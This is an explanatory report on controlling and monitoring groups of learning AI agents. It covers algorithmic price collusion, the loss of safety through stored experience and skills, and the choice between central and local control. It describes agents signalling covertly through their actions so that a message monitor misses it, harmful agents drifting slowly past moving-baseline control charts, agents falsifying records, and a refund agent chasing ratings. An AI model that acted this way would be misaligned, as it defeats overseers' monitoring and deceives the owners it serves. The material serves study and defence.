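The result also depends on the learning method. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found much lower prices when a program also works out what it would have earned from the prices it didn't choose. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Deng, Schiffer and Bichler compared Q-learning with newer methods based on neural networks. The newer methods generally settled closer to the competitive price, and competition between different methods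 tended to lower the risk of collusion further. Results for Q-learning therefore probably overstate the risk for some programs that use other methods.

By contrast, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, proves that two sellers' prices can end up near the monopoly level even though neither threatens to punish the other. This happens when one seller uses any learning rule that guarantees low regret and the other chooses a pricing strategy that earns at least as much as picking prices at random. A tester has to look at the price level itself, because each program could pass a reasonable individual test and forcing a price cut would reveal no punishment.

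A seller can run its own program against copies, but it usually can't test it against the programs its rivals use. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents that belong to one organisation, agents that share a platform with agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. The shop's six refund agents are the easiest to test, because one owner can test the whole group. When agents from several companies interact, they can fail in ways that no single company's controls can address. Reid and colleagues say that researchers and standards bodies still need to develop methods for evaluating such groups. A platform could require its members to submit their programs for a joint test, but on the open internet nobody can require this.

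### Safety loss through stored experience

Testing whether an agent still refuses harmful requests after months of work takes more care than measuring prices. In the coding experiment by Shao and colleagues, learned strategies cut refusals of malicious requests by 45 percentage points, but the share of requests that succeeded rose by only 20 points, to 20.6%. After learning, the agent neither refused nor carried out a quarter of the requests. Refusal counts alone would therefore overstate the harm, but a test that ignored them would miss much of the change in behaviour.

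Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience is enough to make agents less safe. They let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then gave them harmful tasks. The models' weights never changed. On three sets of harmful tasks, every model complied more often with the experience than without it. On one set of browser tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rise of six percentage points could be chance in a single test, but compliance rose in all 21 comparisons.

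Extra text in a prompt can distract a model, so the researchers also replaced the experience with instructions of the same length. The rates on the browser tasks stayed close to their original levels, at 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude, so the content of the experience was responsible for the change. It consisted mostly of examples of how to complete tasks, and Zhao and colleagues argue that it pushed the agents towards acting when they should have refused. Giving an agent more of these examples at once made the problem worse. When its experience also included refusals, the agent complied with fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones, which a test of safety alone would have missed.

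These results show that experience can make an agent more willing to follow a harmful instruction, but not that it will do harm without being asked to. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies that risk through skills, which are procedures an agent saves and reuses. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends private settings files to a team address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent again sends the files to an outside address.

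The researchers ran 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated blocks of malicious and harmless tasks, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. They erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so any lasting change had to come through it. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. In 15 combinations, learning also improved performance on the earlier harmless tasks, so an owner who looked only at performance could easily choose a dangerous method.

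Mao and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent saved an unsafe skill, whether it retrieved the skill later and whether it then caused harm. Separate records make the test much more useful, because an agent that does no harm today may still have saved an unsafe skill that it hasn't needed yet. The shop could likewise check which lessons its agents write, which ones they read and what they do next.

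However, half of the tasks before the new session were malicious, far more than most agents would meet. All the agents also used the same underlying model. The researchers built the sequences from patterns chosen because a malicious task could produce an unsafe skill or make a related harmless task go wrong. The study therefore shows that several popular designs can carry harm from earlier tasks into later ones, but an owner can't use it to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

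Tools that agents build for themselves can cause similar trouble. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might build a tool, followed by a similar task with a security risk. In one case, the agent had to unpack an ordinary archive file, then one that might contain a path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the 25 cases. Testing only the first task could have missed most of this behavior. Because all the cases targeted known security weaknesses, this figure doesn't show how often agents behave unsafely in everyday work either.

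### Does every isolated society decay?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* makes the broadest claim about accumulated experience, that a society of agents can't stay safe if it keeps evolving in isolation. The paper's mathematical model treats safety as closeness to an ideal distribution of outputs. In each round, the agents produce *N* samples and then train only on those samples. If some kind of safe behaviour has probability *q*, the chance that it never appears in a round is

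(1 − *q*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*Nq*)

If a behaviour occurs once in 5,000 outputs, the chance that 5,000 samples contain no example of it is about 37%. The training data might then include no refusals of some rare but dangerous request, and nothing in that round would help the agents keep refusing it.

This is a plausible way to lose safe behaviour, but the proof doesn't establish that every isolated society must decay. It shows that agents cut off from the ideal can't gain information about it, which is compatible with their keeping all the information they started with. The argument for decay depends on further assumptions, including that some important safe behaviour has already become rare and that training on other examples doesn't help preserve it. The paper's formal conclusion is that isolated evolution "typically" moves towards worse safety, which is weaker than its claim of impossibility.

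The evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is weaker still. It consists of selected conversations, such as one in which agents adopted an invented religion about lobsters. These show what can happen, but we can't tell how often it happens without a count of ordinary conversations. Some of the posts may also have been deliberate role-play.

The researchers also ran two small systems for 20 rounds, using a model with 8 billion parameters. In one, an agent that wrote questions and an agent that answered them trained each other. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. Both became easier to manipulate into harmful answers and less accurate on a set of 817 factual questions. In the system that retrained its models, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Harmfulness was already high at the start,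 so the test is weak evidence about models that resist such attacks well. The researchers also didn't run a comparison group that received outside correction, so we can't tell how much of the decline was due to isolation.

Most deployed groups aren't isolated in this sense. The shop's agents get new complaints every day, and people test what the agents have learned before releasing it. If those tests bring in reliable information about what is safe, the theorem doesn't apply. Outside information isn't enough by itself, though, since the refund agent learned the wrong lesson from customer ratings.

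*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe through changes to their models, memories, tools and workflows. Nearly all the evidence comes from text and code. The one exception is the computer-using agent studied by Shao and colleagues, whose rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after it trained itself. The survey leaves open whether a system can stay safe with no human input, which is fair given the evidence so far.

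Zhao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both studied agents that learned only from their own experience. A shared file could make the problem better or worse, as the shared record did in the collusion game. The shop can test this by running three versions of its fleet on the same customers: one with learning switched off, one in which each agent keeps private notes, and one with the shared file. If only the version with the shared file gets worse, sharing is the cause.

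The shop also needs enough test questions at each stage. With ten questions, it would miss a 5% failure rate about 60% of the time, but with 60 questions, only about 5% of the time. The agents must not learn from these questions, or the test would change the fleet.

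## Choosing between central and local control

If the shared file is making the fleet worse, the shop can give each agent private notes or have one component approve every lesson before the other agents read it. Both remedies change only how the fleet learns, though most people would call the first local control and the second central control. Each agent still decides its own refunds, and the payment service can still refuse them.

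### Who decides, who learns and who can overrule

An owner can answer these questions separately, and the answers need not match.

| Question | Central | Local | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | One component chooses every agent's actions. | Each agent acts on what it has seen itself. | A centre hands out jobs, and each agent chooses how to do its own. |
| Who learns? | One component learns from everyone's experience and sends all agents the same update. | Each agent learns from its own experience. | Agents propose lessons, and a centre tests and releases them. |
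| Who can overrule? | One component can block any agent. | Each agent carries its own limits. | Each agent has its own limits, and a centre limits the total. |

The shop's plan combines local decisions, mixed learning and central overruling of payments. This works because capping total refunds takes less information than deciding each one. A central controller would have to read all 600 complaints a day to decide every refund, while the payment service needs only a running sum to enforce a cap. Central overruling, for instance by a shield that guards the whole group, can therefore be practical where central decisions aren't. If the owner doesn't appoint a central controller, one may still emerge among the agents, as a coordinator did among OpenAI's agents in 2026.

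### Planning with separate information

The strongest theoretical argument for central control concerns information. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) studied agents that share one goal and know how their surroundings respond to actions, but each have only their own observations. The task is to find the best joint plan for a limited number of steps.

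If one planner sees the full state of the world, a computer can find the best plan in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With two or more agents that see different things, the problem becomes complete for the complexity class NEXP, so any method of finding the best plan must take more than polynomial time on some problems. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

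Suppose two agents act for five rounds. In each round, an agent chooses one of two actions and then sees one of two signals. Its plan must specify an action for every sequence of signals it might have seen so far, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 of these. Each agent therefore has 2³¹, or about 2 billion, possible plans, and there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans.

A planner that sees both agents' signals can work backwards from the last round, choosing the best pair of actions for each history separately. With 69,905 possible histories and four pairs of actions for each, it compares about 280,000 options. The separate agents can't plan this way because one agent's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on signals the first agent hasn't seen. Adding a sixth round raises the number of pairs of plans to about 10³⁸, but the central planner's options only to 4.5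 million.

The theorem is about finding the best possible plan in the worst case. A shop's problem is much easier, because it can accept a plan that is merely good and most of its customers deal with only one agent. Still, the result suggests that letting the agents share what they see, if they can do it quickly enough, may help more than a cleverer planning method. If they can't, the owner should divide the work so that each agent's actions affect the others as little as possible.

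### Actions that carry messages

Agents without a shared view can also coordinate by signalling to each other through their effects on the system they control, though their owner may not want them to discover this. Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 paper *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* described the method.

Two controllers, A and B, take turns pushing a number, with the goal of bringing it to zero. The number starts at a random value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. A measures it exactly, but A's push adds a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the push. B then measures the resulting number with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1, and can push it without penalty. The total penalty is A's penalty plus the square of the final number.

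If B could see what A sees, A would do nothing, B would cancel the number exactly, and the penalty would be zero. When controllers share their information, the best rules for problems of this type make each push proportional to what the controller sees. Such rules are therefore natural to try when A and B have separate information, and the best pair gives an average penalty of 0.96.

Witsenhausen found a better pair. A pushes every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5. B now only has to tell apart two values that are ten units apart, so the noise almost never misleads it. The average cost is

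0.04 × average of (|*x*| − 5)² ≈ 0.40

where *x* is the starting number. Later researchers used more than two levels and reduced the cost to about 0.167, but nobody has proved what the minimum is.

A's pushes signal to B where the number is. A would look faulty if judged by itself, because it moves small numbers away from zero, but this behavior is why the pair does well.

Agents can still communicate after their message channel is closed if they can see the effects of one another's actions. For example, a shop's refund agents that share a payment record could learn to pay £9.99 instead of £10 when they suspect fraud. This code could develop without anyone designing it, because agents that happened to use it would do better, and a monitor that read only messages would miss it. The shop can reduce the incentive to use such a code by giving agents an open way to report suspected fraud. It can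 also show them only rounded totals, but this would make legitimate coordination harder too.

### Stable alone, unstable together

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it runs. In the 1980s, Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic studied systems in which each part has its own adaptive controller, and showed that controllers that are stable alone can become unstable when even weak connections link them. Their models run in continuous time, but a simple version in steps, with invented numbers, shows one way this can happen:

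*x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + *c*

*k*′ = *k* + 0.1*x*²

Here *x* is the controller's error, *k* is how strongly it corrects the error, and *c* is a push from a neighbouring controller. The controller learns by raising *k* whenever there is an error. Corrections work as long as *k* is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove.

The controller does well alone, with *c* = 0. If it starts with *x* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the error falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.075 in three steps, and *k* settles at about 0.63.

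Now suppose the neighbour holds its own output steady, as it should, but a little of that output leaks across, so that *c* = 0.1. The error no longer goes to zero. It settles near *c*/*k*, and the controller responds by raising *k* a little at every step. The cube of *k* grows by about 0.3*c*² per step, so *k* passes 2 after roughly

(2³ − 0.63³) / (0.3 × 0.1²) ≈ 2,600 steps

Halving the connection's strength makes the failure take four times as long to occur, but doesn't prevent it. Before the failure, the controller appears to improve, because its error falls from about 0.16 to 0.05. Then the error swings from side to side, each swing raises *k* further, and the controller can't recover.

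Ioannou and Kokotovic's remedy, the sigma modification, makes the controller slowly forget what it has learned. If *k* also shrinks by 0.05% at every step, growth and decay balance when *k*³ = 0.1*c*²/0.0005. For a push of *c* = 0.1, this gives *k* ≈ 1.26, which is safe, though the error stays at about 0.08. The same rate of forgetting works for any push below 0.2. Each controller can keep learning locally, but to choose the rate, someone has to know how strongly the controllers affect one another.

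### What a centre costs

A centre also makes a large group easier to observe. With 1,200 agents, there are 1,200 links to watch if each agent communicates only with the centre, compared with 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 if the agents can contact one another freely. But everything that passes through the centre has to wait for the centre to handle it.

Suppose the centre can handle 100 requests a second and each agent sends one every 20 seconds. With 1,200 agents, 60 requests arrive each second. If arrivals and handling times are random, the standard queueing formula gives an average delay of 1/(100 − 60) seconds, or 25 milliseconds. With 1,900 agents the delay is 200 milliseconds, and with 2,000 the queue grows without limit. A pilot with 1,200 agents would give little warning of these longer delays.

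The centre is also a single point of failure. If it works 99.9% of the time, the whole group stops for almost nine hours a year. If 1,200 independent agents each work 99.9% of the time, about one is out of action at any moment. The average loss is the same, but when one independent agent fails, its customers can usually turn to another.

Suppose a new lesson has a 1% chance of being harmful. If each of 1,200 agents learns its own lesson, about 12 will learn a harmful one. If the centre learns one lesson for all of them, usually no agent gets a harmful one, but one time in a hundred every agent does. Local learning is safer when the owner can tolerate 12 bad agents but not 1,200, as when the agents share a budget. Central learning is safer when a single bad agent could cause a disaster, because it carries a 1% risk, while at least one of 1,200 agents learning separately is almost certain to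 learn a harmful lesson.

### How errors spread among language-model agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents, across 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task set. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks ranged from financial analysis to software repair. Every arrangement had the same instructions and tools and a matched computing budget.

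In the independent arrangement, agents worked alone and a final component joined their answers without comparing them. In the decentralised arrangement, agents debated each other. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator divided up the work and checked the results. The hybrid arrangement kept the orchestrator and added some direct contact between agents. The last column below shows each arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's.

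| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Extra turns of reasoning | Trace-level error factor | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the factor of 17.2 from the text the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed at 53% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues' estimate for failed tasks is a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

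The trace-level factor had no significant effect of its own on performance after the analysis accounted for other differences. It seemed to matter more on tasks that a single agent already did well. However, the researchers used one value of the factor for each arrangement across all six task sets, so it is hard to separate the effect of spreading errors from other differences between the arrangements.

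Agents forgot or left out established information in 16–25% of cases at baseline, and in 8.3% with an orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, rose from 1.8% in the centralised arrangement to 12.4% in the hybrid, so a mixture can combine the weaknesses of its parts. The task mattered even more than the arrangement. Centralised agents solved 81% more of the financial problems than a single agent, because they could research different parts of a company at once. In a crafting game where each step depended on the last, they solved half as many as a single agent.

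The study covered groups of at most nine agents. Its formula would give more than half a million turns for a group of 1,200, which probably means the formula should not be extended that far.

### When a checker is worth having

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of why a checker helps. Suppose *n* agents work on separate parts of a job, each makes an error with probability *p*, and any error spoils the result. If a hub catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors, the job fails with probability

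1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

When *p* is small, the share of jobs that fail is about *np*(1 − *d*). With six agents, each with a 2% error rate, and no hub, 11.4% of jobs fail. A hub that catches 74% of errors cuts this to 3.1%.

The calculation leaves out the hub's own mistakes. If those mistakes spoil more than about 8.6% of jobs, the group does better without the hub. The calculation also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model that all read the same file.

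Experiments with planted errors give some support for using a checker. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports that, with older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, faulty agents reduced accuracy by 5.5 points in a hierarchy, 10.5 in a flat group and 23.7 in a chain. The researchers attribute the hierarchy's smaller loss to a higher-level agent that saw several answers to the same subtask. This advantage disappears if every agent does a different job, because the checker has no answers to compare. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes the same point about agents that divide a task among themselves.

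More contact between agents isn't always better, because it can spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an agent that becomes more likely to adopt an error each time another agent repeats it. If each agent has an independent 20% chance of passing the error on, an agent that reads five others has a 67% chance of adopting it. This fits earlier findings, reviewed in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, that groups do best with moderately sparse contact.

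Stronger models may not be better at checking one another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total agreement and hardly corrected one another, while small models stayed more independent. If that holds generally, an owner who relies on agents to check their peers should retest those checks after every upgrade.

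### Later tests of the arrangements

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes this threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service, which is close to the shop's situation. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, comparing a single agent with a central group. In the group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy.

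The central group solved fewer tasks than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 percentage points lower. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the group would win, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. The best reason for having extra agents was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but they didn't measurably do so. Many conversations ended because the group had used up its computing budget.

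This isn't a fair test of every central design. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and that agent carried out only a quarter of its orders exactly as written, below the 90% the researchers had planned to require. They built a fix that raised the figure to 72% in a small trial, but didn't repeat the main experiment. They also didn't measure how errors spread, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the factors of 17.2 and 4.4. Still, the study gives the shop a reason to let one agent handle each customer from start to finish.

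Some mixed arrangements look more promising. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, had agents work in a fixed order, each reading the finished work of those before it and then choosing its own role. With 16 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, this scored 0.875 for quality, compared with 0.767 when a coordinator assigned the roles. In a pilot with a smaller model, agents that all chose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks, did worst. Weaker models did better with fixed roles. An AI judge gave all the scores, which measure the quality of written solutions, not whether a group stays within bounds. The fixed order also makes the last agent wait for all the others.

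Another approach coordinates agents through a searchable store of messages. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), each search returns a limited number of messages, so the amount each agent reads doesn't grow with the group. The researchers tested up to 128 agents, and the group kept working when some dropped out. The search ranks messages partly by how often other agents have cited them. Citations were a good guide to quality in these tests, but in a group that keeps learning, a bad lesson that is cited often could also rank highly. The ranking rule is therefore a form of central control, even though no agent gives orders, and the owner should test it as one.

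### Governing agents through markets

All these arrangements assume that one owner can choose the structure, which may not be possible when the agents belong to different owners. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes governing groups of agents through markets and institutions.

"Distributional AGI Safety" argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's, might first appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills. Testing each agent separately would then miss the most important capability, which belongs to the whole network. The paper proposes sandbox economies, in which agents trade with one another under market rules, backed by audits, reputation systems and oversight.

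Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people use knowledge that no central planner could collect. Prices can do something similar for agents with separate information. If the shop's agents could trade their daily allowances, a busy agent could buy more from the others without changing the total. Nobody would have to read all the complaints or know how each agent learns.

Markets can also fail. Sellers' programs may learn to keep prices high, as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study did, and a reputation system gives agents an incentive to chase ratings, as the refund agent did. A market therefore needs its own group-level bounds, such as a limit on how far prices may stay above costs.

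Penalties also have to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose an agent gains £30 by breaking a rule, the platform catches 20% of violations, and a caught agent loses a reputation worth £100. The expected loss is only £20, so cheating is profitable. A deposit of more than £50, which the agent forfeits if caught, would make cheating unprofitable. But if the agent's owner can register it again under a new name, the reputation is worth almost nothing, and the deposit has to exceed £150. Markets therefore depend on reliable identities, and *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) makes registration one of the foundations of a safe open network.

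Even a well-set penalty works only if it influences the agent's behaviour. A language-model agent may not maximise profit, and its owner may not let losses affect what it learns. A deposit also doesn't help if the possible harm is much larger than the amount deposited, so the platform still has to block some actions outright.

A market's failures are also hard to contain. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the term "permeability" for how much a sandbox economy and the outside world affect each other. A completely sealed economy would be useless to people, so some harm can always escape. Agents can also make thousands of decisions before a person reacts, so the operator has to set limits in advance.

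A market combines central and local control. Agents make their own decisions and may learn locally, but someone has to keep the accounts, verify identities and expel members that break the rules. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework for such markets, and the case for it is strongest where the agents' owners have no common manager. A shop with six agents of its own can get most of the benefit with just tradable allowances and a payment service.

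### Matching the arrangement to the conditions

| Question | Conditions that favour central control | Conditions that favour local control | Conditions that favour a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Agents' jobs depend heavily on one another, and their observations can reach a centre in time. The centre can check the results and makes few mistakes itself. | Jobs hardly affect one another, or agents must act before a centre could reply. One agent can handle a whole case. | Agents need one another's finished work, and the models are capable enough to choose their own roles. |
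| Who learns? | One agent with a harmful lesson could cause a disaster, and the owner can test lessons before release. | Agents work in different conditions. The group can tolerate a few bad agents but not the same mistake in all of them. | Agents make useful discoveries that others need, but a shared mistake would be costly. |
| Who can overrule? | The bound concerns a total or a joint action, and a centre can enforce it with little information. | An agent must stop faster than a message can travel, or the link to the centre may fail. | Some dangers are immediate and others build up across the group. Several owners share a platform that can enforce caps, deposits and identities. |

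## Monitoring a group whose normal behaviour moves

The power to overrule agents is useful only if a monitor notices when they need overruling. Normal behaviour in a learning collective changes over time, so the monitor has to distinguish useful learning from problems.

### What to measure

The shop can record four kinds of evidence about its refund agents.

| What to record | Example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
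|---|---|---|---|
| Memory writes | A new lesson in the shared file | A bad lesson before any agent uses it | A lesson that looks harmless but has harmful effects |
| Messages | One agent advises another to approve a claim | Coordination and spreading errors | Signals that agents send through their actions |
| Actions | Refunds, database changes and blocked payments | What agents tried to do, even if they failed | Whether the customer deserved the refund |
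| Outcomes | Wrongful refunds that an audit finds | Actual harm | Harm that hasn't happened yet |

These records, like those behind the bounds, should come from software that the agents can't edit, since agents falsified records in the OpenAI incident of 2026. Xing and Lin recommend observing agents individually and as a group. The group measures they suggest include resource use, coordination quality and departures from expected plans.

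Records of actions give only modest early warning of failure. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored monitors by the chance that they would rank a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so guessing scores about 0.5. On 660 customer-service runs, the best monitor averaged 0.645 across four points in the run, and the best score with the complete record was 0.665. The corresponding scores on software repair were 0.818 and 0.850. Some of the success in software repair may have come from measuring the size of a run. An apparent gain from tracking how a run's steps depended on one another disappeared when the researchers adjusted for size more flexibly.

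### Control charts and false alarms

A control chart is a standard way to decide whether a measurement is unusual. Walter Shewhart developed it for factories about a century ago. The operator takes a set of earlier observations as the baseline, calculates their mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and sets two limits:

*μ* − *kσ* and *μ* + *kσ*

An observation outside the limits raises an alarm. The usual choice is *k* = 3.

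The shop's approved refund rate is 20%, with a daily standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the group's limits are 15.1% and 24.9%. A single agent handles only 100 complaints a day, so its rate varies more, and its limits are 8% and 32%.

The shop needs a chart for the group and one for each agent. If all six agents drift to a refund rate of 26%, the group's chart raises an alarm on about 73% of days, but each agent's own chart does so on only about 7%. If instead one agent jumps to 50% and the others don't change, that agent's chart shows the problem immediately, while the group's rate rises only to 25%. In a group of 1,200 equally busy agents, the same jump would raise the group's rate by 0.025 percentage points.

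But individual charts produce a lot of false alarms. Under a normal distribution, 0.27% of observations fall outside three standard deviations even when nothing is wrong. With 1,200 agents checked every hour, that gives

1,200 × 24 × 0.0027 ≈ 78 false alarms a day

If each false alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, they add up to 13 hours of work a day. A person who receives this many could easily overlook a real alarm, and missed warnings were also part of the OpenAI incident. One hourly chart for the whole group would raise a false alarm only about every 15 days.

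Wider limits raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. With *k* = 5, the 1,200 charts together would raise a false alarm about once every two months, but a shift of three standard deviations would trigger an alarm in only 2.3% of checks.

A short baseline makes the load worse, because it gives less reliable estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the exact false-alarm rate for normally distributed observations and a baseline of *w* of them:

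P(|*t*| > *k*·√(*w*/(*w* + 1)))

where *t* follows Student's t-distribution with *w* − 1 degrees of freedom. With 200 observations in each baseline, the 1,200 agents would cause about 90 false alarms a day. With 20, they would cause about 250. These averages hold even if the agents influence one another, but the alarms would then tend to arrive in bursts.

### Turning fifty answers into one number

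The refund rate is easy to chart, but many changes in behaviour have no obvious measure. Helm and colleagues tried to construct one in a simulation of five agents, each with a language model and its own searchable memory. The agents answered 50 questions. Forty of the answers never changed, and each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at every step.

Each agent began with the answers to ten questions. Eight of these answers were permanent and two changed over time, and the simulation kept those two up to date in the agent's memory. The agent could learn everything else only by asking other agents. At each step, an agent chose another at random and asked it five questions, favouring questions it hadn't asked recently.

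The researchers compared two kinds of memory. An agent with static memory stored an answer only if it believed it didn't already have one. An agent with dynamic memory stored every substantive answer it received and gave more weight to recent ones. Both kinds of agent answered the permanent questions almost perfectly. On the changing questions, agents with static memory soon fell to about 20% accuracy, which is what an agent would score if it knew only the two answers that the simulation updated for it. Agents with dynamic memory did much better, though their accuracy varied more because updated answers took time to spread.

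The monitor then reduced the agents' answers to one number for the group:

1. It asked every agent all the questions and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It measured how far apart each pair of agents' answers were, including pairs from different times, and placed every agent at every time on a line so that the distances matched as closely as possible.
3. It compared the positions of all five agents at one time with their positions at another, which gave a distance between the two times.
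4. It placed the times themselves on a line. The position of each time was the group's reading, which went on the control chart.

Suppose five agents are at 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. If only the last one moves, from 2 to 5, the straight-line distance between the group's old and new positions is 3. If all five move by 1, the distance is √5, or about 2.2. The distance shows that the group has changed, but not which agent changed or whether the change was good.

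This monitor needs access to every agent and many extra answers. With 1,200 agents and 50 questions, a single check requires at least 60,000 answers. In larger simulations, the researchers checked a fixed panel of 100 agents, which would cut this to 5,000. But they made sure the panel included a harmful agent, which a real owner couldn't do.

The method also placed each reading on a scale based on the whole history, including what happened after that reading. A live monitor would have to set its scale from an earlier reference period. If the group was already misbehaving then, the monitor's later measurements would be distorted.

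### Fixed and moving baselines

The operator can calculate the limits once, from readings in an initial period (a fixed baseline), or recalculate them before each check from the latest *w* readings (a moving baseline).

Helm and colleagues compared a fixed baseline with a moving one on a group with dynamic memory and no harmful agent. The fixed baseline used readings from steps 100 to 300. After that, the group drifted below the lower limit as its agents learned new answers, and the chart raised repeated false alarms. The moving baseline used the previous 200 readings, so its limits followed the drift and the group stayed mostly within them.

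The researchers then added an agent that started giving the others a planted answer. When the agent switched to this behaviour abruptly, the chart with a moving baseline raised several alarms in a row. When the harmful behaviour developed gradually, the chart's limits moved with it and the chart raised few alarms. Meanwhile, the other agents' accuracy slowly fell, then levelled off.

Simulations with up to 100,000 agents used a simple rule in place of the language model. In some settings, most honest agents adopted the planted answer without any rise in alarms. In others, alarms became 1.4 to 1.8 times as frequent. The researchers could detect that increase by comparing the group with an otherwise identical one that had no harmful agents, which is another advantage an owner wouldn't have.

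### How a lasting shift becomes normal

Helm and colleagues' detection-window lemma explains why a moving baseline eventually stops responding to a change. Suppose the group's average reading shifts by *δ* and stays there. After *j* steps, *j* of the *w* readings in the baseline come from after the shift, so the baseline's own mean has moved by about *jδ*/*w*. The remaining gap is

(1 − *j*/*w*)·*δ*

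After *w* steps, every reading in the baseline comes from after the shift, so the gap is zero and the chance of an alarm is the same as if the shift had never happened.

The alarms can stop much sooner, because the baseline's standard deviation is larger while it contains both old and new readings, and this widens the limits. The table shows the approximate effect for hourly, normally distributed readings with a 200-hour baseline, limits at three standard deviations and a sudden shift of four.

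| Hours since the shift | Share of baseline from after the shift | Chance of an alarm at that check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 10 | 5% | 43% |
| 20 | 10% | 14% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 50% | Under 0.001% |
| 200 | 100% | 0.27% |

The chart almost certainly detects this shift in the first few hours. Two days later, it raises fewer alarms than it would for a healthy group and is less sensitive to any new problem. An operator shouldn't take the lack of alarms to mean that the problem has gone away. The original alarm should stay on until someone has explained what caused it, and the baseline should stop updating in the meantime.

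A chart that adds up small deviations responds better to modest shifts. One common version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, keeps a running total *C*:

*C*′ = max(0, *C* + *z* − 0.5)

where *z* is the distance of the latest reading above the baseline mean, in standard deviations. It raises an alarm when *C* passes a threshold such as 5. After a shift of one standard deviation, *C* grows by about 0.5 per step, so it reaches the threshold in about ten steps. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations would take 44 steps on average.

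But the type of baseline still matters. Helm and colleagues point out that a CUSUM chart with a moving baseline also comes to treat the shift as normal, and one with a fixed baseline also counts legitimate learning as evidence of trouble. They suggest running both kinds of chart on a moving baseline, because one may catch harmful drift that the other misses.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

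A monitor that accepts gradual learning can also accept gradual harm. Helm and colleagues prove this for charts with a moving baseline. Under their assumptions, harmful agents can move the group by a limited but real amount while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as they like. They also argue that with a fixed baseline, legitimate changes that exceed the limits will set off false alarms.

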